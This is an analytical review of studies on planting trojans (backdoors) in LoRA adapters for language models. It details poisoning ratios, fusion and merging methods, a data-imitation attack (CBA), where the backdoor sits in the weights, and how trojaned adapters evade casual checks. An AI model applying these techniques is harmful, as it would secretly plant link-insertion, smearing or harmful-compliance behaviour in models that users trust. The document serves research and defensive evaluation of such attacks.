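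An experiment with one small model and one task can show that a LoRA adapter can hold a reliable trojan with almost no loss of accuracy, and that the trigger may be broader than the attacker's examples. It can't establish how much poisoned data other adapters need. This task is about as easy for an attacker as a task can be, because the adapter gives a one-word answer and the trojan only has to swap one label for the other. A trojan that has to write a convincing paragraph or call a tool may need more or less data. The Llama result also shows that nobody can yet predict which part of a trigger phrase a given model will learn to respond to.

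### Where the hidden behaviour sits

A simple way to locate a trojan in an adapter is to delete one part of the adapter and see whether the trigger still works. Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with adapters that help Llama-2-7B solve maths problems. One adapter had a hidden behaviour that inserted a company's name into answers about a different company. Another made answers about a chosen politician more negative, which the researchers measured using positivity scores from GPT-3.5 on a scale of 0 to 100.

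| Part removed | Answers with the inserted name | Positivity of answers about the politician |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 31.8 |
| Query | 95% | 32.6 |
| Key | 90% | 29.7 |
| Value | 75% | 63.3 |
| Output | 82.5% | 58.7 |
| Feed-forward | 35% | 68.7 |
| None (clean adapter) | 0% | 76.2 |

Removing the feed-forward part weakened both trojans the most. It cut the share of answers containing the inserted name from 92.5% to 35%, and the adapter kept its maths skill. The adapter scored 0.3045 on MathQA, a test of maths word problems, compared with 0.3022 for a clean adapter and 0.2767 for the base model alone. The adapter with the sentiment trojan scored 0.3082 after the same removal.

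Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that the feed-forward part dominates and that removing the other parts has a much smaller effect. That is fair for the inserted name but too strong for the sentiment trojan. For that trojan, removing the feed-forward part closed about 83% of the gap between the trojaned and clean adapters, while removing the value part closed 71% and removing the output part closed 61%. These percentages add up to more than 100, so the parts can't each hold a separate share of the trojan. They probably work in sequence, so that disrupting any of several steps weakens the trojan's effect.

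The comparison also favours the feed-forward part because it is much bigger. If an adapter for Llama-2-7B covers every attention and feed-forward matrix at the same rank, the feed-forward part holds about 58% of its parameters and each attention part about 10%. We would therefore expect deleting the feed-forward part to do more harm than deleting any one attention part.

*LoRATK* partly addresses this problem. Liu and colleagues took a sentiment trojan for Llama-3.1-8B and removed its five parts in every combination of one to four. The trojan worked 100% of the time in the 15 combinations that kept the feed-forward part, even when all the attention parts, about a third of the adapter, were gone. It worked 0% of the time in the 15 combinations that removed the feed-forward part.

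The split is much cleaner than in 2024, but the test was also easier to pass. The adapter seems to have held only the trojan and no advertised skill, and the researchers ran each experiment once. They measured only the hidden behaviour, so the test can't show whether a useful adapter would stay useful without its feed-forward part. The only evidence on that question is the 2024 maths scores.

Lelle also used activation patching, which leaves the adapter whole. The trojaned adapter processed 30 injections with the trigger, but at four neighbouring layers Lelle replaced the output of one type of matrix with the output the clean adapter had produced for the same message. If the trojan depends on that matrix in those layers, the trigger should stop working. Without replacement, the trigger worked on 73.3% of the messages. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix, which writes the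 block's result back into the model's running state, at layers 18 to 21 of 28 cut this to 3.3%. Replacing the output of the "gate" matrix, an earlier step in the same block, cut it to 10%.

Replacing the attention value matrix never brought the rate below 46.7%. Lelle concludes from this that the value matrix plays no causal role, but a fall from 22 messages to 14 is hard to dismiss completely. The experiment also compared only one trojaned adapter with one clean one. Still, the feed-forward blocks mattered most both here and in the removal tests, which used a different model family and a different kind of task.

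### A habit of training

These trojans ended up in the feed-forward blocks, but attention matrices alone can evidently hold both the trojan and the task skill. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues also trained adapters that changed only attention matrices, using a mixture of ordinary task data and trojan data. The hidden behaviour appeared on 99.5–100% of triggered inputs, and the adapters answered commonsense questions about as well as adapters without a trojan. When training can change both attention and feed-forward matrices, it tends to store the trojan in the feed-forward ones, perhaps because they have more parameters to adjust.

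Liu and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. When they combined a trojan stored only in feed-forward matrices with adapters that changed only attention, the trigger worked between 0.17% and 1.5% of the time. But the same tables list what appears to be an identical combination under another method's name, with a success rate of about 98%. The near-zero results may therefore come from a mistake in combining the files, so they are weak evidence about where Qwen models store trojans or against a general rule.

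The backdoor's location suggests a simple repair. A defender could delete the feed-forward part of a suspect adapter without knowing the trigger, which is one motive for pruning as a defence. The 2024 maths adapters still worked well after this deletion, but more than a third of the answers still contained the inserted name. An adapter whose real skill depends on its feed-forward part would presumably lose some of that skill too.

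A defender also cannot judge an adapter by which parts of the model it changes. The attention-only experiments show that an adapter can carry a trojan without changing the feed-forward matrices, and an attacker who expects defenders to delete feed-forward updates can train an adapter without them. Rejecting every adapter that has a feed-forward part would also exclude most honest adapters for some models. At least 70% of the LoRA adapters that Liu and colleagues counted for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed the feed-forward matrices.

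## Training a trojan in while keeping the advertised skill

An attacker can train a trojan into an adapter while barely changing its scores on multiple-choice tests, but preserving its ability to write working code is harder. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues found that the same training method lowered the scores of commonsense-reasoning adapters by 0.1 percentage points on average and those of coding adapters by 27.

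An adapter that does badly at its advertised task loses users and invites suspicion, because the skill is the main thing a user can test without knowing the trigger.

### Two goals for one set of weights

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the ones the trainer wants. If a share $p$ of the training examples is poisoned, the adapter's weights $\theta$ have to serve two goals:

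$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{skill}}(\theta) + p\,L_{\text{trojan}}(\theta)$$

A change that lowers the second term may raise the first. As long as the training data includes ordinary examples, training penalizes such changes. If the attacker trains only on poisoned examples, $p$ equals 1, so the first term disappears and nothing protects the skill.

Training only on poisoned examples can also make the trojan too broad. If every example contains the trigger, the adapter can fit the data by relying on any feature the examples share, and it may learn to give the attacker's response to everything. When the data also includes ordinary examples, the adapter has to learn to respond to the trigger itself.

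In Dong and colleagues' tests on LLaMA, an early family of open models from Meta, the adapter's small size seemed to hurt the trojan more than the skill. They had expected size to be the main obstacle, since a few million numbers have to store both. Plain poisoning often needed about 30% poisoned data before the trigger worked reliably, but the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed as that share grew. In earlier studies of full fine-tuning, quality fell as the poisoned share rose. Dong and colleagues suggest that an adapter has too few parameters to do the same damage, though they didn't test this explanation.

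That 30% is far above the 4.2% that Lelle needed for a message-labelling adapter. Inserting a particular link into a long answer is harder to learn than swapping one label for another, and the models were different too. ChatGLM2, a Chinese-English model with 6 billion parameters, needed only 1% in the experiments by Dong and colleagues.

### Mixing, continuing and rewriting

The simplest method is to mix poisoned examples into the data for the advertised skill and train a new adapter on the mixture. The ordinary examples preserve the skill and teach the adapter how to behave when the trigger is absent. However, the attacker needs suitable training data for every advertised skill and has to train each adapter from scratch.

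An attacker without the data used to teach a skill can download someone else's adapter and continue training it on poisoned examples. This is an obvious option because most publishers in the hub sample that Chen and colleagues examined had not released their full training data. The downloaded adapter already has the skill, but further training can overwrite it. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, also affects honest fine-tuning.

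POLISHED, a method from Dong and colleagues, is a variant of mixing that uses a stronger language model to make the poisoned examples more coherent. If the trigger is just added to an ordinary question and the attacker's content to the answer, the example reads like two unrelated texts. The stronger model rewrites the question so that the trigger fits naturally. It then either paraphrases the old answer and the attacker's content into one fluent reply or writes a new reply that includes the content. Dong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and paid less than $20 per dataset.

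The rewriting teaches the model to work the attacker's content into a sensible answer, which makes the hidden behaviour more convincing when it appears. Dong and colleagues also expected the adapter to learn the connection between trigger and content as knowledge about the subject, which might be easier than memorising an out-of-place sentence.

On LLaMA, POLISHED adapters generally produced the attacker's content more often than adapters trained on crude examples. The reverse was true on ChatGLM2, where, with 1% poisoned data, the crude adapters produced it more than 90% of the time and the POLISHED adapters less than 20%.

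Dong and colleagues attribute this failure to the variety that rewriting introduces. At least 90% of the rewritten sentences containing the attacker's content were distinct in the Chinese medical data for ChatGLM2, compared with 44% or 59% in the data for LLaMA, depending on the rewriting method. A sentence that always starts the same way is easier to memorise, so natural variety can make a trojan harder to learn. The paper's introduction presents POLISHED as more effective than earlier attacks in general, but the ChatGLM2 results don't support that.

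### How well ordinary answers held up

Dong and colleagues trained adapters for LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 9,846 general-purpose questions and answers in several languages. They also trained adapters for ChatGLM2 on 10,000 Chinese medical questions and answers. The hidden behaviour was inserting a link to a fake website or recommending an invented drug. Separate experiments covered tool-using agents.

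They tested the LLaMA adapters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The largest drop in score was 4 percentage points, on the 13-billion-parameter model. A user would need well over a thousand questions to detect a drop that small reliably. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge already in the base model, so an adapter could lose the skill it was trained for without the score falling much.

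False activation was also rare. On ordinary test questions, the attacker's content appeared in at most 0.18% of answers on average for every combination of model and method. The worst single adapter reached 0.97% (5 of 518 answers). A user who asked that adapter 100 similar questions would have about a 62% chance of seeing the content at least once. At 0.14%, the average for POLISHED on the largest model, the chance would be 13%. So someone who uses an adapter every day could still see the content even if the rate is under 1%, although they would have to recognise the link as suspicious to discover the trojan.

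To judge longer answers, Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare each adapted model with GPT-3.5 on 80 instructions. These are the counts for the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, with the largest share of poisoned data in this comparison:

| Adapter | Better than GPT-3.5 | Comparable | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19 | 16 | 45 |
| POLISHED, paraphrased answers | 12 | 24 | 44 |
| POLISHED, new answers | 19 | 23 | 38 |

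Dong and colleagues emphasise that the trojaned adapters lost fewer comparisons, but the version with paraphrased answers also won seven fewer. If a tie counts as half a win, the three adapters score 27, 24 and 30.5 out of 80, so there is no clear change.

Thirty computer science graduate students who knew about poisoning attacks then compared answers from clean and trojaned models. For each of two trojaned models, they read ten pairs of answers to ordinary questions, with the order shuffled, and chose the better answer and the model they thought was trojaned. One trojaned model had a POLISHED adapter, and the other had an adapter made by fusion, which adds a separately trained trojan to an existing adapter.

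| Trojaned model | Quality score (0.5 = equal) | Detection score (0.5 = guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| POLISHED | 0.586 | 0.407 |
| Fusion | 0.583 | 0.426 |

The students slightly preferred the trojaned models' answers and, perhaps for that reason, suspected the clean model a little more often. They said they had relied on features such as length and formatting, which did not help them identify the trojaned model. Their task was in one way easier than a real user's, because they knew that one model in each pair was trojaned and could compare it with a clean one. But ten pairs per model is a small sample, and the slight preference could come from the choice of questions.

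Dong and colleagues first planned to show the students triggered answers, but left them out of the final test because the non-existent web address was an obvious clue. With the address removed, the students found these answers as fluent as the clean ones. An attacker with a real website would avoid this clue.

The trojaned adapters also did about as well as clean ones on truthfulness tests, which covered made-up facts, flattery and correcting false claims in a question. Some fusion adapters did better than their clean counterparts. Dong and colleagues point out that a good truthfulness score could attract the users an attacker most wants to mislead.

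Fusion adapters trained with little poisoned data often mixed languages in ordinary answers, which would have been easy to notice. In one case 46.5% of answers mixed languages, compared with 20% for the base model. Dong and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean lower quality, because GPT-4 judged the fusion adapters comparable. However, several of the GPT-4 counts for fusion add up to only 61, 70 or 71 comparisons instead of 80. A user who asked a question in English would also probably mind getting half the answer in another language.

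In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues object that none of this tests a specific skill. The objection is strongest for the medical adapter, because Dong and colleagues compared the wording of its answers with reference answers, which can't establish whether the advice was correct. It is weaker for the LLaMA adapters, because GPT-4 and the students judged their advertised skill, general conversation.

### Code and maths on Llama-2

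The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues did test specific skills, using one adapter that helps Llama-2-7B write code and another that helps it solve maths problems. The researchers continued training each adapter on poisoned examples. The trojans were the two described earlier, which insert a company's name or make answers about a politician more negative. The maths scores come from MathQA, and the code scores come from MBPP, which tests whether a model can write short Python programs.

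| Model | Code (MBPP) | Maths (MathQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.174 | 0.2767 |
| With clean adapter | 0.198 | 0.3022 |
| With sentiment trojan | 0.220 | 0.2928 |
| With inserted-name trojan | 0.194 | 0.2985 |

The trojans worked. In the coding adapter, the positivity score for answers about the politician fell from 73 to 30, and 85% of the relevant answers named the company.

The drops are small in absolute terms, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the skills were "almost unaffected", but the clean adapters had not added much skill. The clean maths adapter improved on the base model by 0.0255. The adapter with the sentiment trojan kept 0.0161 of that improvement, or 63%, and the one with the inserted-name trojan kept 85%.

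The code scores are too noisy to rank the adapters. They are consistent with MBPP's standard test set of 500 problems, where the difference between 0.198 and 0.194 is two problems. The sentiment trojan's apparent gain is 11 problems, which could be chance. These results show that continued training did not greatly damage coding skill, but they can't rule out a moderate loss.

### Three skills on Llama-3.1

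In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues ran a larger test on the more capable Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested commonsense reasoning with eight question sets, medical knowledge with exam questions, and code with MBPP. They combined each skill with three trojans, which made the model insult the user, refuse to help, or comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They repeated this with adapters for each of five combinations of target modules.

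| Advertised skill | Clean adapter | Mixed training | Continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 87.53 | 87.44 | 41.28 |
| Medical exam questions | 65.03 | 64.88 | 23.62 |
| Code | 43.7 | 16.88 | 10.55 |

The scores are percentages averaged over the adapters. The trigger worked at least 99.5% of the time on average with both methods and all three skills, so keeping the skill did not make the trojan less reliable.

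Mixed training left scores on both kinds of exam question almost unchanged. Even the smallest adapters, where limited capacity should do the most harm, had room for both the advertised skill and the trojan. These adapters changed only the query and key projections, and they scored 86.94 on commonsense reasoning with a trojan and 86.71 without one.

Code lost 61% of its score under the same method. One possible reason is that a single wrong line can make a program fail, while a slightly disturbed model can still pick the right answer on a multiple-choice question. Another is that trojan examples probably made up a larger share of the training mixture for code, because MBPP is a small dataset. Fusion did less damage to code in the same tests, so the trojan's presence alone can't explain the loss. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment once, but a drop of 27 points, averaged over many adapters,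 is too large to blame on chance.

The average of 41.28 for continued training is misleading because only one of the 15 adapters scored near it. Six scored above 80 and eight scored below 22. The base model scores 70.38 without an adapter.

| Parts the adapter changed | Clean | Complies with harmful requests | Insults the user | Refuses to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, value | 87.55 | 86.16 | 9.33 | 3.66 |
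| Query, key | 86.71 | 83.73 | 84.34 | 42.89 |
| Query, key, value | 87.37 | 85.11 | 17.53 | 0.82 |
| All attention | 88.23 | 87.17 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 87.79 | 87.08 | 21.56 | 9.77 |

A model can get a fair number of multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so a score near zero means that it has stopped giving recognisable answers. These adapters had probably learned to insult the user or refuse even without the trigger, as one would expect from training on triggered examples alone. The trojan that makes the model comply with harmful requests did little damage here because it teaches the model to answer, which the test also requires. A commonsense test wouldn't reveal whether that compliance had spread to harmful requests without the trigger.

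The damage also depended on the base model and the trigger. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, continued training with the same triggers lowered the commonsense reasoning score only from 86.18 to 85.08. On Llama, the average rose from 41.28 to 71.53 when the trigger required all three phrases instead of any one, perhaps because the longer trigger was easier to tell apart from ordinary text. But with the three-phrase trigger, Mistral's code score fell from 34.3 to 9.21 and its medical score fell from 60.00 to 49.56.

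This seems to contradict the 2024 result that continued training barely affects code, but differences between the experiments may explain it. In 2024 the poisoned set was very small compared with the data that taught the skill, and the trojans changed answers on one subject instead of replacing every triggered answer with an insult or a refusal. Llama-2 also had less coding ability to lose. Together, the studies suggest that continued training can preserve a skill, but an attacker can't rely on it.

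Liu and colleagues also write that POLISHED doesn't consistently keep both the skill and the trojan. They list plain mixing and fusion among the methods they tested, but not POLISHED, so the claim needs a direct test.

### What a quick check would catch

There is good evidence that a trojan leaves performance intact on multiple-choice reasoning and medical exam questions after mixed training. The evidence for general conversation is reasonably good, and comes from GPT-4's judgements and a small human study. Neither method preserved Llama-3.1's performance on code. The results of continued training ranged from no visible loss to complete failure, so they don't support a general claim.

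A user would notice the worst failures, such as an insult in reply to a simple science question, within the first minute of testing. The loss of coding skill would take slightly longer to spot. If a user tries ten problems like those in MBPP, an adapter with the average score after mixed training has about a 48% chance of solving no more than one, compared with 3% for the clean adapter. Ten problems would therefore often expose a bad coding adapter, if the user knows roughly how many a good one should solve.

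The same trial is useless against the commonsense adapters because their average scores differ by only 0.09 points. Measuring a gap that small would take more than a million questions. Reading the answers closely wouldn't help much either, since the graduate students did poorly with a clean model for comparison.

A poor result isn't evidence of a trojan either, because many clean adapters on public hubs are mediocre. Published averages also include failures that an attacker would never upload. An attacker who trains 15 adapters and finds eight broken can publish the best of the other seven.

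## Adding a trojan to an existing adapter without retraining it

An attacker can train a trojan adapter once and add its weights to someone else's adapter, which needs no further training. This step is called fusion. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues did this to adapters that help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with commonsense reasoning. With their preferred kind of trojan adapter, the trigger worked about 96% of the time and the average reasoning score fell by less than three points. Coding adapters lost more performance, and the method worked less well on a second model.

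### Why both behaviours can survive

A LoRA update is a grid of numbers that the software adds to a weight matrix, so anyone can add two updates to the same matrix:

$$(W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{skill}} + \Delta W_{\text{trojan}})\,x = W_0x + \Delta W_{\text{skill}}\,x + \Delta W_{\text{trojan}}\,x$$

For a given input $x$, each update contributes exactly what it would alone. The combined adapter keeps the skill if the trojan update contributes almost nothing on ordinary inputs, and keeps the trojan if the skill update doesn't outweigh the trojan update when the trigger appears.

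In an invented example, an input has only two numbers. Both updates have rank 1, so each responds according to how far the input points in one direction. The skill update responds to (1, 0), the direction of ordinary questions. The trojan update responds to the direction that the trigger adds to the input. If that direction is (0, 1), it is at right angles (orthogonal) to ordinary questions. If it is (0.3, 0.95), its overlap with them is 0.3.

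| Input | Skill response (orthogonal) | Trojan response (orthogonal) | Skill response (overlap 0.3) | Trojan response (overlap 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Trigger alone | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Ordinary question with the trigger | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If the adapter's update and the trojan's update respond to orthogonal input directions, each affects only its own kind of input, and a question that contains the trigger gets both at full strength. If the directions overlap by 0.3, every ordinary question also gets 30% of the trojan's effect. The user may not notice, because a small effect often doesn't change which output scores highest. A larger overlap would cause false activations.

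The equation is exact for one matrix, but a model has many layers. Once the adapters change the first layer's output, every later layer receives different inputs than it would with either adapter alone. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a condition from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues under which adding updates still works: each update must affect the model's output only on inputs from its own task. Large-scale pre-training brings models closer to meeting this condition, and ordinary fine-tuning partly reverses that. A trojan fits the condition well because its "task" is the narrow set of inputs that contain the trigger.

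The angle between two weight updates may not reliably predict whether they interfere, so someone who wants to know whether a trojan survived has to test the combined model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adding updates assumes they occupy roughly orthogonal parts of the weight space, and *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that public adapters often don't. But *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) cites work in which simple angles were not a stable predictor of interference between adapters. One possible reason comes from *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), which traces successful addition to tasks that rely on different features and treats orthogonal weights as a consequence of that separation.

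There is also a practical trap in adding adapters, because an adapter file stores $A$ and $B$ separately. Adding the two $A$ matrices together and the two $B$ matrices together gives the wrong result:

$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two terms belong to neither adapter. Placing the matrices side by side avoids them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}B_1 & B_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{pmatrix} = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

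The combined file's rank is then the sum of the two original ranks. Liu and colleagues used this exact form, so stray terms don't explain the losses they measured.

### FUSION and the benign adapter's diluting effect

Dong and colleagues designed FUSION for an attacker who can download a popular adapter but doesn't have its training data. They first train an adapter to associate the trigger with the attacker's content much too strongly. Used on its own, this adapter would also insert the content into some answers to prompts without the trigger. They then add it to a benign adapter, which brings those answers closer to normal.

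To see this in the two-number example, suppose the skill update's response counts towards the right answer, the trojan's response counts towards the attacker's content, and the base model favours neither. An over-trained trojan with twice the strength responds to an ordinary question with 0.6. With the trojan alone, the attacker's content outscores the right answer by 0.6 to 0 and appears without a trigger. After the attacker adds the benign adapter, the right answer outscores the attacker's content by 1 to 0.6. When the question contains the trigger, the attacker's content still scores higher, by 2.6 to 1.3.

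Dong and colleagues explain the dilution through attention. Attention weights must add up to one, so when the benign adapter strengthens the links between ordinary words, it weakens any unwanted link between those words and the attacker's content. They present this as an intuition, and it is probably incomplete, since in removal tests on other trojans most of the hidden behaviour was in the feed-forward weights. They also warn that dilution is not enough when there is too much poisoned data, and the attacker's content can then appear in more than 90% of ordinary answers.

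They tested the method on Guanaco, Vicuna, Alpaca and LongForm, four benign derivatives of LLaMA. Vicuna is a complete fine-tuned model, so the test also covers the case where a user attaches an adapter to a descendant of the model it was made for. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across the four derivatives, all with the same share of poisoned data.

| Trojan adapter | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 33B |
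|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning, trigger and content at the start | 0–2.1% | 0–68.9% | 0–91.7% |
| Ordinary poisoning, trigger and content at the end | 0–1.0% | 19.9–32.6% | 26.5–91.7% |
| POLISHED, paraphrased answers | 38.0–71.0% | 48.7–76.3% | 69.5–94.4% |
| POLISHED, new answers | 2.5–16.4% | 22.6–40.5% | 18.5–47.7% |
| FUSION | 79.9–99.8% | 89.6–99.6% | 99.6–100% |

Ordinary trojans could reach attack success rates of nearly 100% before fusion, but the rate fell below 3% in 13 of their 24 combinations with a benign derivative. FUSION's rate stayed at about 80% or higher in every combination. Its smallest lead over ordinary poisoning was 8.3 percentage points, on the largest model, where some ordinary trojans also remained effective after fusion.

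The FUSION adapters had low rates of false activation. For each model size, they produced the attacker's content in at most 0.11% of ordinary answers on average, and the worst single adapter did so in 0.39%.

Fusion sometimes damaged the trojan as well. On the 33-billion-parameter model, two FUSION adapters trained with less poisoned data began the attacker's sentence in 96% and 93% of triggered answers, but their measured success was about 12 points lower because the model often failed to finish the sentence with the right link.

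In other experiments, too, trojans trained in the usual way only partly survived merging. In a small 2024 test, Liu and colleagues merged a trojaned coding adapter with a clean maths adapter, and the attacker's chosen company appeared in 55% of the relevant answers.

*LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness in image classifiers. After the malicious model was merged with other people's models, an existing attack worked more than 98% of the time if the attacker had fine-tuned the whole model, but 30–59% of the time if the attacker had used LoRA. Yin and colleagues suspect that LoRA's weight changes are too small to have their full effect after merging. Their method amplifies the malicious part of the update, and it worked more than 98% of the time on one image dataset.

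A user who combines several adapters could therefore weaken a crude trojan by accident. This is not a reliable defence, because FUSION trojans are designed to keep working when adapters are combined.

### One trojan adapter for many skills

Liu and colleagues make the broader claim in *LoRATK* that an attacker can train one trojan adapter and reuse it with adapters for many different skills. Their preferred trojan adapter changes only feed-forward matrices, where their removal tests had located the hidden behaviour. The attacker trains it on trojan data alone and then adds it to any downloaded adapter for the same base model.

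They compared this with two alternatives. In plain merging, the trojan adapter changes the same matrices as the adapter it joins, so the attacker needs a different one for each combination of target modules. In their version of FUSION, the trojan adapter always changes every attention and feed-forward matrix. These are the average results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent:

| Method | Commonsense score | Attack success | Medical score | Attack success | Code score | Attack success |
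|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean adapter | 87.53 | – | 65.03 | – | 43.7 | – |
| Plain merging | 85.86 | 55.33 | 60.17 | 84.83 | 18.56 | 96.43 |
| FUSION | 80.88 | 89.53 | 60.86 | 98.86 | 27.41 | 99.56 |
| Feed-forward only | 84.82 | 95.83 | 62.68 | 98.00 | 34.87 | 99.60 |

Plain merging preserved the commonsense skill best but did not carry the trojan reliably. Its attack success ranged from 34% to 96.5%, depending on which matrices the adapters changed. The trojan's training data also affected success. In a related test with a different trigger rule, rewriting the training responses raised the success rate of a trojan that insults the user from 0.6% to 27.55%. A low score for plain merging may therefore be due to the particular trojan as much as to the merging method.

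One group of adapters pulls down the feed-forward-only average of 84.82. Commonsense adapters that changed only the query and key projections fell to 75.89, from 86.71 when clean, while the other four groups lost less than one point each. The same group largely explains FUSION's lower average, since its score fell to 59.78 under that method. Without this group, FUSION would average about 86.2 and the feed-forward-only method about 87.1.

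Liu and colleagues call FUSION's loss of commonsense skill unacceptable, but it is caused by adapters that target only the query and key modules, which an attacker would rarely encounter. Of the 796 LoRA adapters they counted for this base model, 789 used one of four other combinations of target modules. The feed-forward-only method has a clearer advantage in attack success. With the query-key group excluded, its trigger worked about 95.5% of the time, compared with 87.2% for FUSION.

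With the feed-forward-only method, the coding adapters' score fell by about a fifth, from 43.7 to 34.87. On 20 similar problems, a clean adapter would solve about nine on average and the trojaned one about seven, a difference a user could easily put down to luck. The loss was much larger when Liu and colleagues trained the trojan and the coding skill together, which left a score of 16.88. Adding weights can evidently do less damage than training on mixed data, perhaps because the original adapter's weights stay intact.

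The same methods gave a different ranking on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3:

| Method | Commonsense score | Attack success | Medical score | Attack success | Code score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean adapter | 86.18 | – | 60.00 | – | 34.3 | – |
| Plain merging | 75.19 | 68.70 | 21.56 | 98.70 | 3.03 | 96.33 |
| FUSION | 85.46 | 68.26 | 57.75 | 98.47 | 30.05 | 99.56 |
| Feed-forward only | 84.42 | 83.03 | 53.32 | 98.72 | 19.65 | 98.45 |

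Here the feed-forward-only method reduced the coding adapters' score by 43%, compared with 12% for FUSION. On commonsense reasoning, even the stronger trojan worked only 83% of the time. The base model may not fully explain the difference, because the trigger in this test required all three phrases instead of any one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that FUSION is more competitive on Mistral and say their method may be sensitive to the model family.

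They then ran a third comparison on the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a variant of their method that gives the finished adapter a common combination of target modules, so a hub can't catch it by flagging rare combinations. The variant and FUSION scored almost the same on the medical exam (71.46 and 71.48), but the variant scored higher on code (53.09 versus 38.14). The trigger worked about 97% of the time with both methods. Both results tables are captioned as the code test, but the accompanying text and the score gaps show that one holds the medical exam results.

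The claim that one trojan suits many skills is well supported for exam questions on Llama but less so for code, especially on Mistral. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that other hidden behaviours would survive in the same way. The claim also applies to only one base model at a time, because an attacker needs a new trojan adapter for each.

### The dispute over FUSION

Dong and colleagues say that an attacker can train the FUSION trojan on a "task-unrelated" dataset. Liu and colleagues dispute this in *LoRATK*. Who is right affects how many adapters an attacker could infect with the trojan.

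Liu and colleagues object mainly to the data. Dong and colleagues built the trojan from OASST1, a set of general instructions and answers, and then added it to models such as Guanaco and Vicuna, which other developers had also trained to follow general instructions. The trojan and benign adapters had therefore learned similar things, which may have made them easier to combine. Liu and colleagues also object that Dong and colleagues did not test specific skills and changed the same set of matrices in every trojan adapter.

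The data objection is fair, because success on several general-purpose assistants can't show that the trojan would work equally well in an adapter that writes database queries. But Liu and colleagues also say FUSION's hidden behaviours are limited to misusing a terminal or an email account, which is wrong. The tests on LLaMA derivatives used a trojan that inserts a link into ordinary answers.

In the *LoRATK* results, FUSION also looks less dependent on the task than its critics suggest. *LoRATK* added a FUSION-style trojan to adapters for commonsense reasoning, medicine and code, and the trigger's average success rate on Llama was at least 89% for each skill. On Mistral, FUSION preserved all three skills better than the feed-forward-only method. Liu and colleagues are right that FUSION doesn't reliably preserve every skill, but their own method doesn't either.

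The version of FUSION in this comparison may differ from the original. Liu and colleagues mention the deliberate over-association when summarising Dong and colleagues' work, but they describe their own version only by the matrices that the trojan adapter changes. If they left out the over-association, we can learn little from their results about how strong the original method is.

Part of the dispute is about what "task-unrelated" means. Both methods are task-unrelated in the sense that neither requires the data used to train the benign adapter. However, the scores suggest that neither works equally well for every skill.

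Chen and colleagues make a similar criticism of both teams, writing that using one trojan for many targets "assumes idealized conditions" such as shared datasets and similar tasks. But they cite the 2024 version of the work by Liu and colleagues, and the later *LoRATK* experiments address part of the criticism by testing three unrelated skills.

### Imitating the missing training data

Chen and colleagues proposed the Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack (CBA) in December 2025. It tailors a trojan to each target adapter and is meant for adapters whose makers haven't released the training data.

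CBA first recreates some of that data. A stronger language model reads the adapter's public description and writes suitable questions, which the target adapter answers. CBA keeps questions that activate parts of the adapter that earlier questions did not, so that the data covers more of what the adapter can do. The attacker then uses this data to train a strongly trojaned adapter on top of the original one.

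The final step blends the trojaned adapter with the clean one. CBA scales each of the $r$ numbers that pass from $A$ to $B$ up or down and measures the change in the model's output to estimate how much that number matters to the advertised skill. The more a number matters, the more weight the clean adapter gets in that part of the blend.

The generated data was a good substitute for the original training data. Chen and colleagues trained clean adapters on it and compared them with four public originals. The new adapters scored higher on judging safety, hiding personal details and answering medical questions. The general chatbot scored lower, at 76.1 compared with 83.0, perhaps because a few generated examples can't cover general conversation. Each adapter's generated dataset had between 330 and 1,520 examples, and the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card. Withholding training data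 therefore seems to give a publisher little protection against someone who wants to trojan a copy.

Chen and colleagues tested CBA on six public adapters. Each task score in the table uses a different measure, so the rows aren't comparable.

| Adapter's job | Clean task score | Task score with CBA | Attack success | False activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether chatbot answers are safe | 93.1 | 95.4 | 82.4% | 6.8% |
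| General chatbot | 83.0 | 81.6 | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Hiding personal details in text | 95.7 | 96.3 | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| Medical advice | 64.9 | 64.3 | 67.1% | 33.8% |
| Writing database queries | 93.6 | 93.1 | 94.5% | 25.8% |
| Russian satirical news (lower score is better) | 2.33 | 2.17 | 94.0% | 13.8% |

The adapters largely kept their advertised skills. Their false activation rates were much higher than the rates below 1% that Dong and colleagues reported, but the two teams measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted activations on inputs with an incomplete trigger or a substitute topic, as well as on inputs with no trigger. A trojan meant to attack one politician would count as falsely activated if it attacked another. The rate for the safety judge also includes ordinary mistakes, since the clean adapter scored 4.7% on the same measure.

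A rate of 34.5% means that a tester who tries related names or topics has a good chance of finding the chatbot's trojan without guessing the exact trigger. It doesn't mean that a third of everyday questions would expose the trojan.

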